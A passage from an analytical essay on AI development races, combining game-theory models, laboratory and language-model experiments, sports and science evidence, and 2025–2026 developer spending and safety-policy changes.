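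Doubling how much the developers value winning does not double how far they go. If everyone knows which of them will stop first and both discount the future at 10%, the first stops at about level 12 and the second at about 14. The chance of disaster is 62%, compared with 39% for the firms that wanted only profit.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a shared loss of 30 made the race a coordination problem. If each country also got satisfaction worth 80 from being first, the gain from accelerating would rise from 20 to 40, and the race would become a prisoner's dilemma. Fear that made losing 80 worse would have the same effect. But if a pause means that nobody builds AGI, a developer that wants to win still has a reason to break a mutual pause, while one that only fears a rival's victory does not, because a paused rival cannot win. If a disaster would be as bad as the prize is good, doubling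 the value of winning raises the minimum risk at which a developer would keep to a mutual pause from 50% to 67%.

A strict win maximiser with a committed budget would race unless disaster were certain, because racing gives it some chance of winning and pausing gives it none. Two such developers would both prefer racing to pausing, so they face neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination problem. Better monitoring and more trust would not help, since each would only learn that the other intends to race.

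### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Developers also have to decide when to release a finished product. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each release an AI now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. An unsafe AI causes harm as soon as a firm releases it, but the firm can then withdraw it. The two products may share flaws, so each firm can learn something about its own product from the other's experience.

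The example below uses their set-up with invented numbers. There is a 10% chance that both products are unsafe; otherwise, both are safe. The market is worth 1 in each of two periods. With reliable tests, a firm that releases a safe product first keeps 80% of the market when the other joins, and an unsafe release costs 10 in liability. With useless tests, the first firm keeps 55% and the liability is 15. If both firms release an unsafe product, they split the liability.

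| What the firm and its rival do | Firm's expected profit with reliable tests | Firm's expected profit with useless tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Only the firm releases now | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| Only the rival releases now | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Both wait | 0.45 | 0 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma both when tests are reliable and when they are useless. With reliable tests, both would earn more if both waited for the results. But whatever the other does, each earns more by releasing now, so both release too early. With useless tests, the firms can learn whether the products are safe only if one of them releases. Each would rather let the other take that risk, so both wait too long and earn nothing, although both would profit if both released now.

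Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms move from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the chance is high enough, no firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. Premature release becomes more likely as the first firm's advantage grows or as the products' flaws become more similar. Better testing can make it more or less likely.

Premature release can also be a coordination problem, in which each firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait, but both release because each fears missing out. This happens when a firm learns more from its own tests than it would from its rival's experience in the market, so it gains little by letting the rival go first.

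Waiting "too long" here means waiting longer than would maximise the firms' combined profit. The delay may still be good for everyone else. When an unsafe product would do very great harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases in the first period.

A developer that wants to win is less willing to wait. In the example with useless tests, a firm that valued being first at more than 0.11 would release alone if its rival waited. The rival could then learn from the result, but only if the harm was limited enough for the rival to survive and for the first firm to withdraw the product. Letting a rival release first would protect nobody if the first unsafe release could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

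## Evidence from experiments, sport and science

The previous sections used models to work out what a developer with a given goal would do. In a laboratory contest, researchers set the prize and the rules, then watch how much people spend. They know which amount would be most profitable, so they can see when somebody spends more. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a real company is doing so.

### How much people spend in the laboratory

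In a typical experiment, each subject receives some money and can spend any part of it on a contest for a prize. A subject's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, and they keep whatever they don't spend. Sheremeta (2013) surveyed this research and found that subjects usually spend more than profit maximisers would in a Nash equilibrium, with a median excess of 72%.

For a prize of 100, two profit maximisers would spend 25 each and expect a profit of 25 each. Two subjects who spent 72% more than that would spend 43 each and expect a profit of 7. Four subjects who each spent 72% more than four profit maximisers would spend about 129 in total, and each would expect to lose about 7.

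Subjects don't always overspend in tournaments, where performance depends partly on luck and the best performance wins, or in all-pay auctions between two bidders, where the higher bid wins and both bidders pay. Overspending isn't always bad for society, either. Sheremeta notes that a government might welcome the additional research that comes out of a patent race.

The survey includes other explanations besides a taste for winning. Subjects may misjudge their chances, care how they do compared with others, or make mistakes. Mistakes can raise average spending because overspending lowers expected profit less than underspending by the same amount, so subjects have less reason to correct it. If a rival spends 25, for example, spending 18 too much lowers a subject's expected profit by about 5, while spending 18 too little lowers it by about 10.

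Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, tested more directly for a taste for winning by having subjects bid for a prize worth nothing. Anyone who cares only about money should bid nothing. Some subjects paid to win anyway, and they tended to spend more than others when the prize was real. Boredom or confusion could also explain these bids, so the test suggests a taste for winning but doesn't prove it.

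The main comparison in that experiment gives the idea more support. Four profit maximisers competing for a prize of 100 would spend a total of 75, whether they met in a single contest or in two semi-finals and a final. In the laboratory, subjects spent more in the two-stage contest. A taste for winning would explain this, because a two-stage contest has more victories. If each victory brought satisfaction worth 20, total spending would be 90 in the single contest and 110 in the two-stage contest. Experience reduced overspending in the first stage but not in the second, so mistakes that subjects soon learn to avoid are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

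Subjects in identical positions also spend very different amounts, although the simple theory predicts they would all spend the same. This variation could matter as much as average spending, because in Naudé and Dimitri's model a single strong win maximiser is enough to keep every weaker developer out.

The models are better at predicting the direction of a change. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most such predictions hold in the laboratory despite the overspending. These include the incentive effect (a larger prize increases effort), the size effect (each contestant tries less hard when there are more contestants) and the discouragement effect (contestants try less hard when they are unevenly matched). The experiments therefore support the claim that having many competitors can reduce the effort each one makes, at least when the only cost of effort is money.

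### Choosing whether to enter

In most of these experiments, the researcher decides how many people compete. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) let subjects choose whether to enter. In one contest the best performer took the whole prize, while in the other entrants split the same prize in proportion to their performance. The shared prize attracted more entrants, and total performance was higher. Weaker contestants accounted for most of the difference, while stronger ones performed about as well under either rule.

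The weaker contestants had good reason to prefer sharing the prize. Someone who achieves 20 against a rival's 30 receives 40% of a shared prize, but nothing in a winner-take-all contest. If the AI market also rewards runners-up, it should attract developers that would stay out of a winner-take-all race, without making the leaders try less hard.

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous Entry in Contests*, gave subjects a choice between entering a contest and taking an outside payment. A larger prize attracted more entrants and raised spending, as theory predicts. Free entry should also equalize the earnings of entrants and people who took the outside payment, but their earnings differed. The earlier formulas are therefore better at predicting whether the number of entrants will rise or fall than at predicting the exact number.

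The effect of overspending on entry depends on why people overspend. The table uses the earlier contest, with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 5, and assumes that everyone foresees how much the others will spend.

| Why entrants spend what they do | Each of two entrants spends | Number that enter |
|---|---|---|
| They want profit | 25 | 4 |
| They want profit but misjudge and spend 72% more | 43 | 2 |
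| They get satisfaction worth 72 from winning | 43 | 5 |

With two entrants, an observer could not tell people who misjudge from people who enjoy winning. But the mistakes would keep others out, while enjoyment of winning would lead more people to enter. The five who enjoy winning would each lose about 12.5 in money on average, including the entry cost. Laboratory subjects can bear these losses because the researcher gives them money to spend, much as a developer can if its backers accept losses.

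### A race with safe and unsafe steps

None of these contests lets anyone cut corners on safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose between safe and unsafe steps. Safe steps cost more and are slower. In the paper's main example, an unsafe developer finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe one takes. However, it may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and the larger the share of its steps that are unsafe, the more likely this is. Simulated developers tend to copy whoever earns more, so in effect they pursue profit.

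Suppose the final prize is far larger than anything a developer earns along the way. Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one, and p the chance of a setback if all its steps are unsafe. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times as fast and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Over a given period, both do better by being safe if

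p > 1 − 1 ÷ s

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues in effect ask which would do better against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer beats a safe rival outright and shares the prize with an unsafe one. Safe behaviour therefore spreads if

p > 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × s)

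When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would earn more if they all behaved safely, but unsafe behaviour takes over. The race is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67% and a coordination problem from 67% to 78%.

The 33% threshold assumes that finishing early is valuable in itself, which fits AGI poorly. Han and colleagues divide a developer's winnings by the number of rounds it takes to finish, as if the developer could then start another race. If the race happens only once and the prize doesn't lose value with time, s drops out of both formulas. Two developers then do better if both are safe, whatever the level of risk, and safe behaviour spreads once the risk exceeds 67%.

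Regulation would help under a wider range of conditions when more teams compete, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. Safe behaviour becomes much more common if the prize is a million rounds away instead of a hundred, because developers then care mainly about their earnings in each round. Han and colleagues even find cases in which society would gain from more risk-taking, but they define society as the developers themselves and do not count harm to the public.

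In these simulations, every developer could meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports that unsafe behaviour became less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest.

### People in the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. Each participant represented a company and played against one other person. In every round, both chose a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. They also earned a small amount each round:

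| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had taken only unsafe steps, and it was lower for other players in proportion to their share of safe steps.

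Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones when the maximum risk exceeds 13%. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least about 52%, and mutual unsafety is an equilibrium when it is at most about 92%. Both are equilibria at 60% and 90%, so such players face a coordination problem at those risk levels.

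Players can also copy each other, so a player can earn more by losing than by tying. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival takes only unsafe steps. A player who matches every step ties the race and can expect 6.8 units. A player who takes one safe step and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, faces no setback and can expect 16.6 units. Someone who wanted money would therefore rather lose this race, though someone who wanted to win might not.

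The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han use for comparison predicts a sharp change as the risk rises. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predictions when people respond strongly to differences in earnings.

| Maximum risk | Predicted share of unsafe steps | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

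The actual shares exclude the first round. People acted more safely than the model predicted when risk was low, and much less safely when it was high. Fernández Domingos and Han could improve the model's fit only by assuming that earnings had very little influence on which behaviour spread.

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference in unsafe steps between them. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe steps either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. That group's higher share of unsafe steps is weak evidence for an effect of risk, partly because 69% of the participants analysed in it were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference is no longer statistically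 clear.

The finding in the title came from a later search through the data and is fairly fragile. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. In a simpler analysis that does not account for what both players had just done, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe, partly because unsafe steps are how a player gets ahead.

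There is better evidence that people responded to what their rivals did. In the fullest version of the main analysis, when a player's own last step had been safe and the race was about level, an unsafe step by the rival was associated with about 80% higher odds of an unsafe choice. But even this result falls just short of statistical significance in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

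### Language models in the race game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. The table shows how often the models took unsafe steps in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games.

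The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano took between 12% and 15% of its steps unsafely at every level of risk. No single model could therefore represent a typical human competitor, let alone a company.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive was willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This is evidence that the models follow instructions, rather than evidence of a goal of their own.

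The models may not fully understand the game either. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore make a series of moves that looks sensible without having correctly calculated their expected earnings.

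Two of the models also played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe steps was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These small trials don't isolate the effect of adding rivals, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed.

### From a £2 prize to an AI company

Small experiments are most useful for testing whether a theory describes how people behave when they know the rules. They give good reason to doubt that everyone competes only to make money, but they are much less informative about how much other motives would matter in an AI company.

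A taste for winning may not grow with the stakes. If beating a stranger is worth £1 to someone, it raises the value of a £2 prize by half but makes almost no difference to a prize of billions. Companies also have advisers and boards who might catch mistakes, though a founder with most of the votes can overrule them. On the other hand, winning a race for AGI would bring fame and power that no laboratory experiment can offer. Company leaders may also be more competitive than the average volunteer, as Armstrong and Huck suggested of people at the top of large firms.

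In the race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show whether more competition makes people act less safely. It also did not vary the players' goals, which researchers could do by paying some players for their total earnings and others only for coming first.

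### Football clubs that prefer winning to profit

Professional football provides evidence from real organisations with large sums at stake. Economists have long debated whether clubs want profit or wins. In *Goal! Profit Maximization Versus Win Maximization in Soccer*, Garcia-del-Barrio and Szymanski (2009) examined Spanish and English clubs between 1994 and 2004. They estimated how spending on players affects a club's results and how those results affect its revenue. They then used these estimates to calculate how much a profit-maximising club and a win-maximising club would each spend in response to rivals, and compared these amounts with clubs' actual spending.

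Suppose a club that spends w million on wages earns revenue of 20 × √w million and has no other costs. A profit maximiser would spend 100 million, and a win maximiser that had to break even would spend 400 million. If the club spends 300 million, its behaviour is closer to win maximisation.

Garcia-del-Barrio and Szymanski found that win maximisation described football clubs' behaviour better than profit maximisation did, in both the short and the long term. This is some of the best evidence that organisations can put winning ahead of profit for many years, not just during a short laboratory experiment.

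The method relies on a good estimate of revenue. If the club in the example really earned 30 × √w million, perhaps because success attracts sponsors later, the most profitable wage bill would be 225 million, and spending 300 million would look like an attempt to maximize profit that slightly overshot. Researchers can estimate these figures in football because there are many clubs, public results and a new season every year. There are no past AGI races to learn from, so it is much harder to infer AI companies' goals from their spending.

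The comparison with AI works best for spending by rivals that are already competing. Clubs bid against one another for a limited number of outstanding players, as AI companies bid for researchers. One club's success also directly harms another.

The comparison with football works much less well for entry. A league decides how many clubs play in each division, so clubs cannot reduce that number by spending more. A club that falls behind may be relegated, but another takes its place. Clubs also need opponents to earn money from matches, whereas an AI developer could profit enormously from having no rivals. Football therefore supports the claim that win maximisers spend more, but it does not test Naudé and Dimitri's prediction that they drive weaker competitors out.

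### Scientists who race to publish

Scientists gain recognition by publishing a discovery first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein study how this affects the quality of work in structural biology, where researchers work out the 3D shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Their data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of these structures. It includes objective measures of quality, such as how closely a proposed structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein did not have to rely on other scientists' opinions.

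In their model, scientists decide whether to start a project and how long to work on it. Important projects attract more competitors, so a rival is more likely to finish first. Suppose quality grows with the square root of the time a scientist spends, and publishing second is worth nothing. If the chance of a rival publishing is 5% a month, the scientist does best to work for ten months. If that chance doubles to 10%, the scientist does best to stop after five months, and quality falls by 29%.

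The data fit this account. Hill and Stein used information available before each project was complete to estimate how much attention the structure was likely to attract. The more promising structures had more competitors, and researchers finished them sooner and at lower quality. Lost quality is hard to price, so Hill and Stein give a wide estimate of what it would have cost to improve the low-quality structures, between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971.

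Important projects might also be harder, which could lower their quality even without a race. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, consortia that map a wide range of structures and whose researchers gain less from publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as a structure's promise rose. If difficulty were the only cause, quality should have fallen similarly for both kinds of researcher, so the result suggests that the desire to publish first explains part of the decline. The groups also differed in their funding and choice of projects, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

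In structural biology, then, many competitors and fierce competition go together, if "fierce" means hurrying at the expense of quality. The researchers give up quality rather than money, much as developers in the AI models trade safety for speed. This can happen even when the winner does not take the whole prize. In *Scooped!*, a related study, Hill and Stein found that scientists who lose a race usually still publish and receive much of the credit.

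AI companies have some reasons to behave differently from scientists. Scientists usually have to publish to be recognised, while a company can keep a discovery secret and sell products based on it. A company may also lose customers if its product is poor, which gives it a reason to fix faults that customers can see. The evidence from the structural genomics groups suggests that a developer with less interest in being first would rush less, but those groups had public funding and did not have to worry about losing investors. Other researchers can later improve a poor structure in the Protein Data Bank, but a company that releases a dangerous AI may not be able to correct its mistake.

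## What AI developers pursued in 2025 and 2026, and who entered

AI developers express their goals through charters, company structures and remarks to investors. A company can claim any goal, so a commitment that would require sacrifices to keep is better evidence of its goals than a slogan. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made such a commitment when it promised to help a rival under certain conditions.

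### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. A developer that wanted public benefit would act this way, like the one in the earlier example that bought no research once a trustworthy rival had bought eight units. A strict win maximiser could not keep the promise, because helping the rival would give up its own chance of winning.

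However, OpenAI itself decides which rivals are careful and have good values, so the promise leaves it free to race any developer it distrusts. OpenAI also argues in the charter that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society.

OpenAI also used to cap its shareholders' returns. It said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to avoid an incentive to pursue unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. According to *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. Removing a cap makes the prize larger for investors without changing anyone's goal. In the earlier example of a profit maximiser with no rivals, raising the prize from 1 to 9 increased its research from two units to eight.

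The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, still appoints OpenAI's directors and can replace them, so it can order the company to slow down. Doing so could cost the Foundation a great deal of money. It received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents the stake as an advantage because it gives the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. The stake doesn't show that the Foundation wants to win the race, since a charity can want money for good purposes.

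OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that by 2024 only one sentence remained, which states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is weak evidence of a new goal, because the 2018 charter states the mission in almost the same words and deals with safety under a separate heading.

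A more important change may have come in April 2026, when *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left out OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the evidence doesn't establish that the company would no longer step aside, as Euronews (2026) concluded. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. OpenAI would stay in the race while working with its rivals, so it would give up much less than by stepping aside.

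Altman acknowledges that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power despite its relatively small revenue, and says it does so because it believes in universal prosperity. A profit maximiser that expected much higher revenue later would also buy this much, and so would a win maximiser whose backers could afford it.

### Anthropic's purpose and its founders' control

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its Form S-1 Registration Statement (2026), a document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. The company defines its purpose as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity but warns investors that it may not achieve this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Public shareholders will have no say in running the company.

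*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's seven founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. With the employees' support, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would take control if enough founders left. Anthropic's goal is therefore mostly whatever the founders want. Outside shareholders can neither make the founders put profit first nor stop them from racing at the shareholders' expense.

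Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the company to be at the front but says winning is not the purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy those practices. He denies that the term means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that the company sets a stronger example when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field.

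In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both. He points out, and Amodei accepts, that a company can also set an example from second place. If the example works nearly as well from there, Anthropic has little reason to insist on first place for the public's benefit.

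Amodei cares who wins. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which in the race models counts as high enmity towards those governments. He shows much less enmity towards American rivals, whose safety practices he hopes to improve. A developer with these views might slow down alongside domestic rivals, but not if it thought China would catch up.

The share filing also gives a commercial reason to stay ahead. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that cared only about profit could hold the same belief about the market.

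Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. That balance seems to be evidence against the idea that Anthropic will spend whatever it has to win, but the company had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, which suppliers will take years to deliver.

### The risk of spending too little

In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 earnings transcript*, 2024). He said that even if Google built too much, the infrastructure would last for years and the company could use it elsewhere. A profit maximiser would reason the same way, because it can afford to bet more when it will recover part of a losing bet.

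Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar argument in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the greater risk (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to data centres and other spending in the United States through 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose winning would be worth $4 trillion to Meta, and spending an extra $200 billion would raise its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. That would add $240 billion to Meta's expected winnings, so a profit maximiser would spend the money, even though it would probably not change the result. If the spending raised the chance by only 1 point, it would add $40 billion, and only a developer that valued winning for its own sake or feared a rival's victory would spend the $200 billion. Neither Zuckerberg nor Pichai said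 he would invest at an expected loss, so their remarks show that they believe the prize is large, not that they want to win for its own sake.

Zuckerberg may also fear a rival's victory. In an August 2026 essay, he called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Someone who believed this would have a reason to spend more than was profitable. But Meta also has a commercial interest in persuading people that no rival should dominate AI. Like the founder in the earlier example, Zuckerberg controls most of his company's votes.

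### New developers and their backers

New developers have kept entering the race, although in Naudé and Dimitri's model one strong win maximiser that has to break even keeps every weaker developer out. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, in 2023. Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris the same year and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised $1 billion within about three months. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025, also before it released a product.

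DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, relied on funding from the hedge fund High-Flyer instead of outside investors. DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a model) for many of their models, so people can run them on their own computers. A company that wants profit may do this because free models can attract paying customers to its other services and reduce what rivals can charge.

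Other developers left the race without going bankrupt. Inflection AI raised about $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI later that year. A developer can therefore run short of computing power well before it runs out of money, and its researchers then move to a company with more computing power.

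Losses have not kept developers out. Anthropic has reported a net loss every year since its founding in 2021, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz explains that most of this loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's stock rose, and that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out.

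The model's break-even constraint applies to expected profit over the whole race, so early losses do not violate it. Investors may have expected Anthropic to repay them many times over. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might fall behind. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

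Available funding therefore explains the number of developers better than current profit does. It is harder to tell whether the backers expected to break even or would have accepted a loss, because their estimates of the prize are private and may differ widely. A backer who wants profit and is optimistic about the prize will fund the same developer as one who has a realistic estimate but would accept a loss to see the developer win.

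### Developers that supply their rivals

Large developers have also helped fund or equip their rivals, which the entry model leaves out. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. If Microsoft cared only about money and OpenAI were its only rival, it would compete as though the prize were 27% smaller, because it would still collect 27% of the prize if OpenAI won.

SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also rents it computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. A developer that only wanted to win would make this deal if the money helped it more in the race than the computing power helped Anthropic. A developer that feared Anthropic's victory would need an even higher price. The simplest explanation is that SpaceX wants the revenue, whether or not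 it also wants to win. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz suggests that SpaceX should probably give up the race and supply computing power instead.

If it did, there would be one fewer developer, but the remaining ones would have more computing power, so the race could still become faster.

### How much the largest companies spent

The table shows four large companies' planned capital spending for 2026, in billions of dollars, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

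| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | More than 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | More than 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of this went on chips and data centres, though these also serve customers unconnected to AGI. Alphabet's capital spending was $13 billion a quarter when Pichai made his remark in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026 it was more than $50 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times figures.

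At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft mostly kept to their plans despite disappointing results. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day, and growth slowed in Amazon's online shopping and advertising (The Business Times, *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026). In the earlier example of three developers that had each bought eight units, only the one with a fixed budget kept buying eight when the value of the prize fell.

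This is not enough to conclude that these companies have such budgets. The bad news was mostly about their older businesses, while cloud computing sales grew by 48% at Microsoft's Azure and by more than 100% at Google. The companies had also already spent over $515 billion of the year's total. Microsoft made a small cut, but only because its suppliers delivered late. Plans for 2027 would be a better test because the companies have had time to respond.

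They may also have less freedom to ignore investors in 2027. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after capital spending, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet and Meta have planned large sales of securities to raise money. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026. Companies that depend on new investors come closer to the break-even model, because investors can refuse to provide more money.

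Competition from chatbots has also led Google to add more AI to its search engine, and the popularity of these features has made search less profitable. A monopolist would have little reason to do this, but a profit-maximising company with rivals would do it if it expected to lose the customers to them otherwise.

The rise in spending could come from a change in goals, but a larger expected prize would also explain it. In the simplest contest, two profit maximisers competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. If two more developers join and the prize doubles, each spends 37.5. Both the number of developers and the amount each spends have risen, though every developer still wants only profit.

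Comparing OpenAI's spending before and after its restructuring does not isolate the effect of the new structure, because nobody can observe what the company would have spent under the old one. The restructuring also made it easier to raise money and increased what investors could gain. In the same period, the technology improved and OpenAI's rivals spent more.

### How long a lead lasts

The value of spending more depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Pichai told investors in 2024 that models were roughly converging on similar basic capabilities. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The remark appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.

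Competitors also released models close together that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, and Google's Gemini Neon had received very positive feedback, according to Mowshowitz.

If leads last only months, no developer has yet won the kind of prize that most race models assume. Short leads also make rushing more tempting. Contestants in laboratory experiments try harder when they are evenly matched, and a developer with a small lead can lose it by testing a product for a few more weeks.

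### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models for dangers, when earlier testers had been given months. A developer seeking profit would also shorten testing if it expected to lose more money from a late release than from the risk of a mistake, so the shorter testing does not show that OpenAI wanted to win for its own sake.

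In the same month, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. It said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This policy partly resembles Polborn's model, in which every player loosens its safety limits to match the least careful one. The conditions should stop OpenAI from loosening its limits that far, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

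Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predict similar behavior when developers know one another's capabilities, because the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, whatever its own goal. Dropping the pledge is therefore good evidence that Anthropic felt pressure from its rivals, but weak evidence that it cared less about the public.

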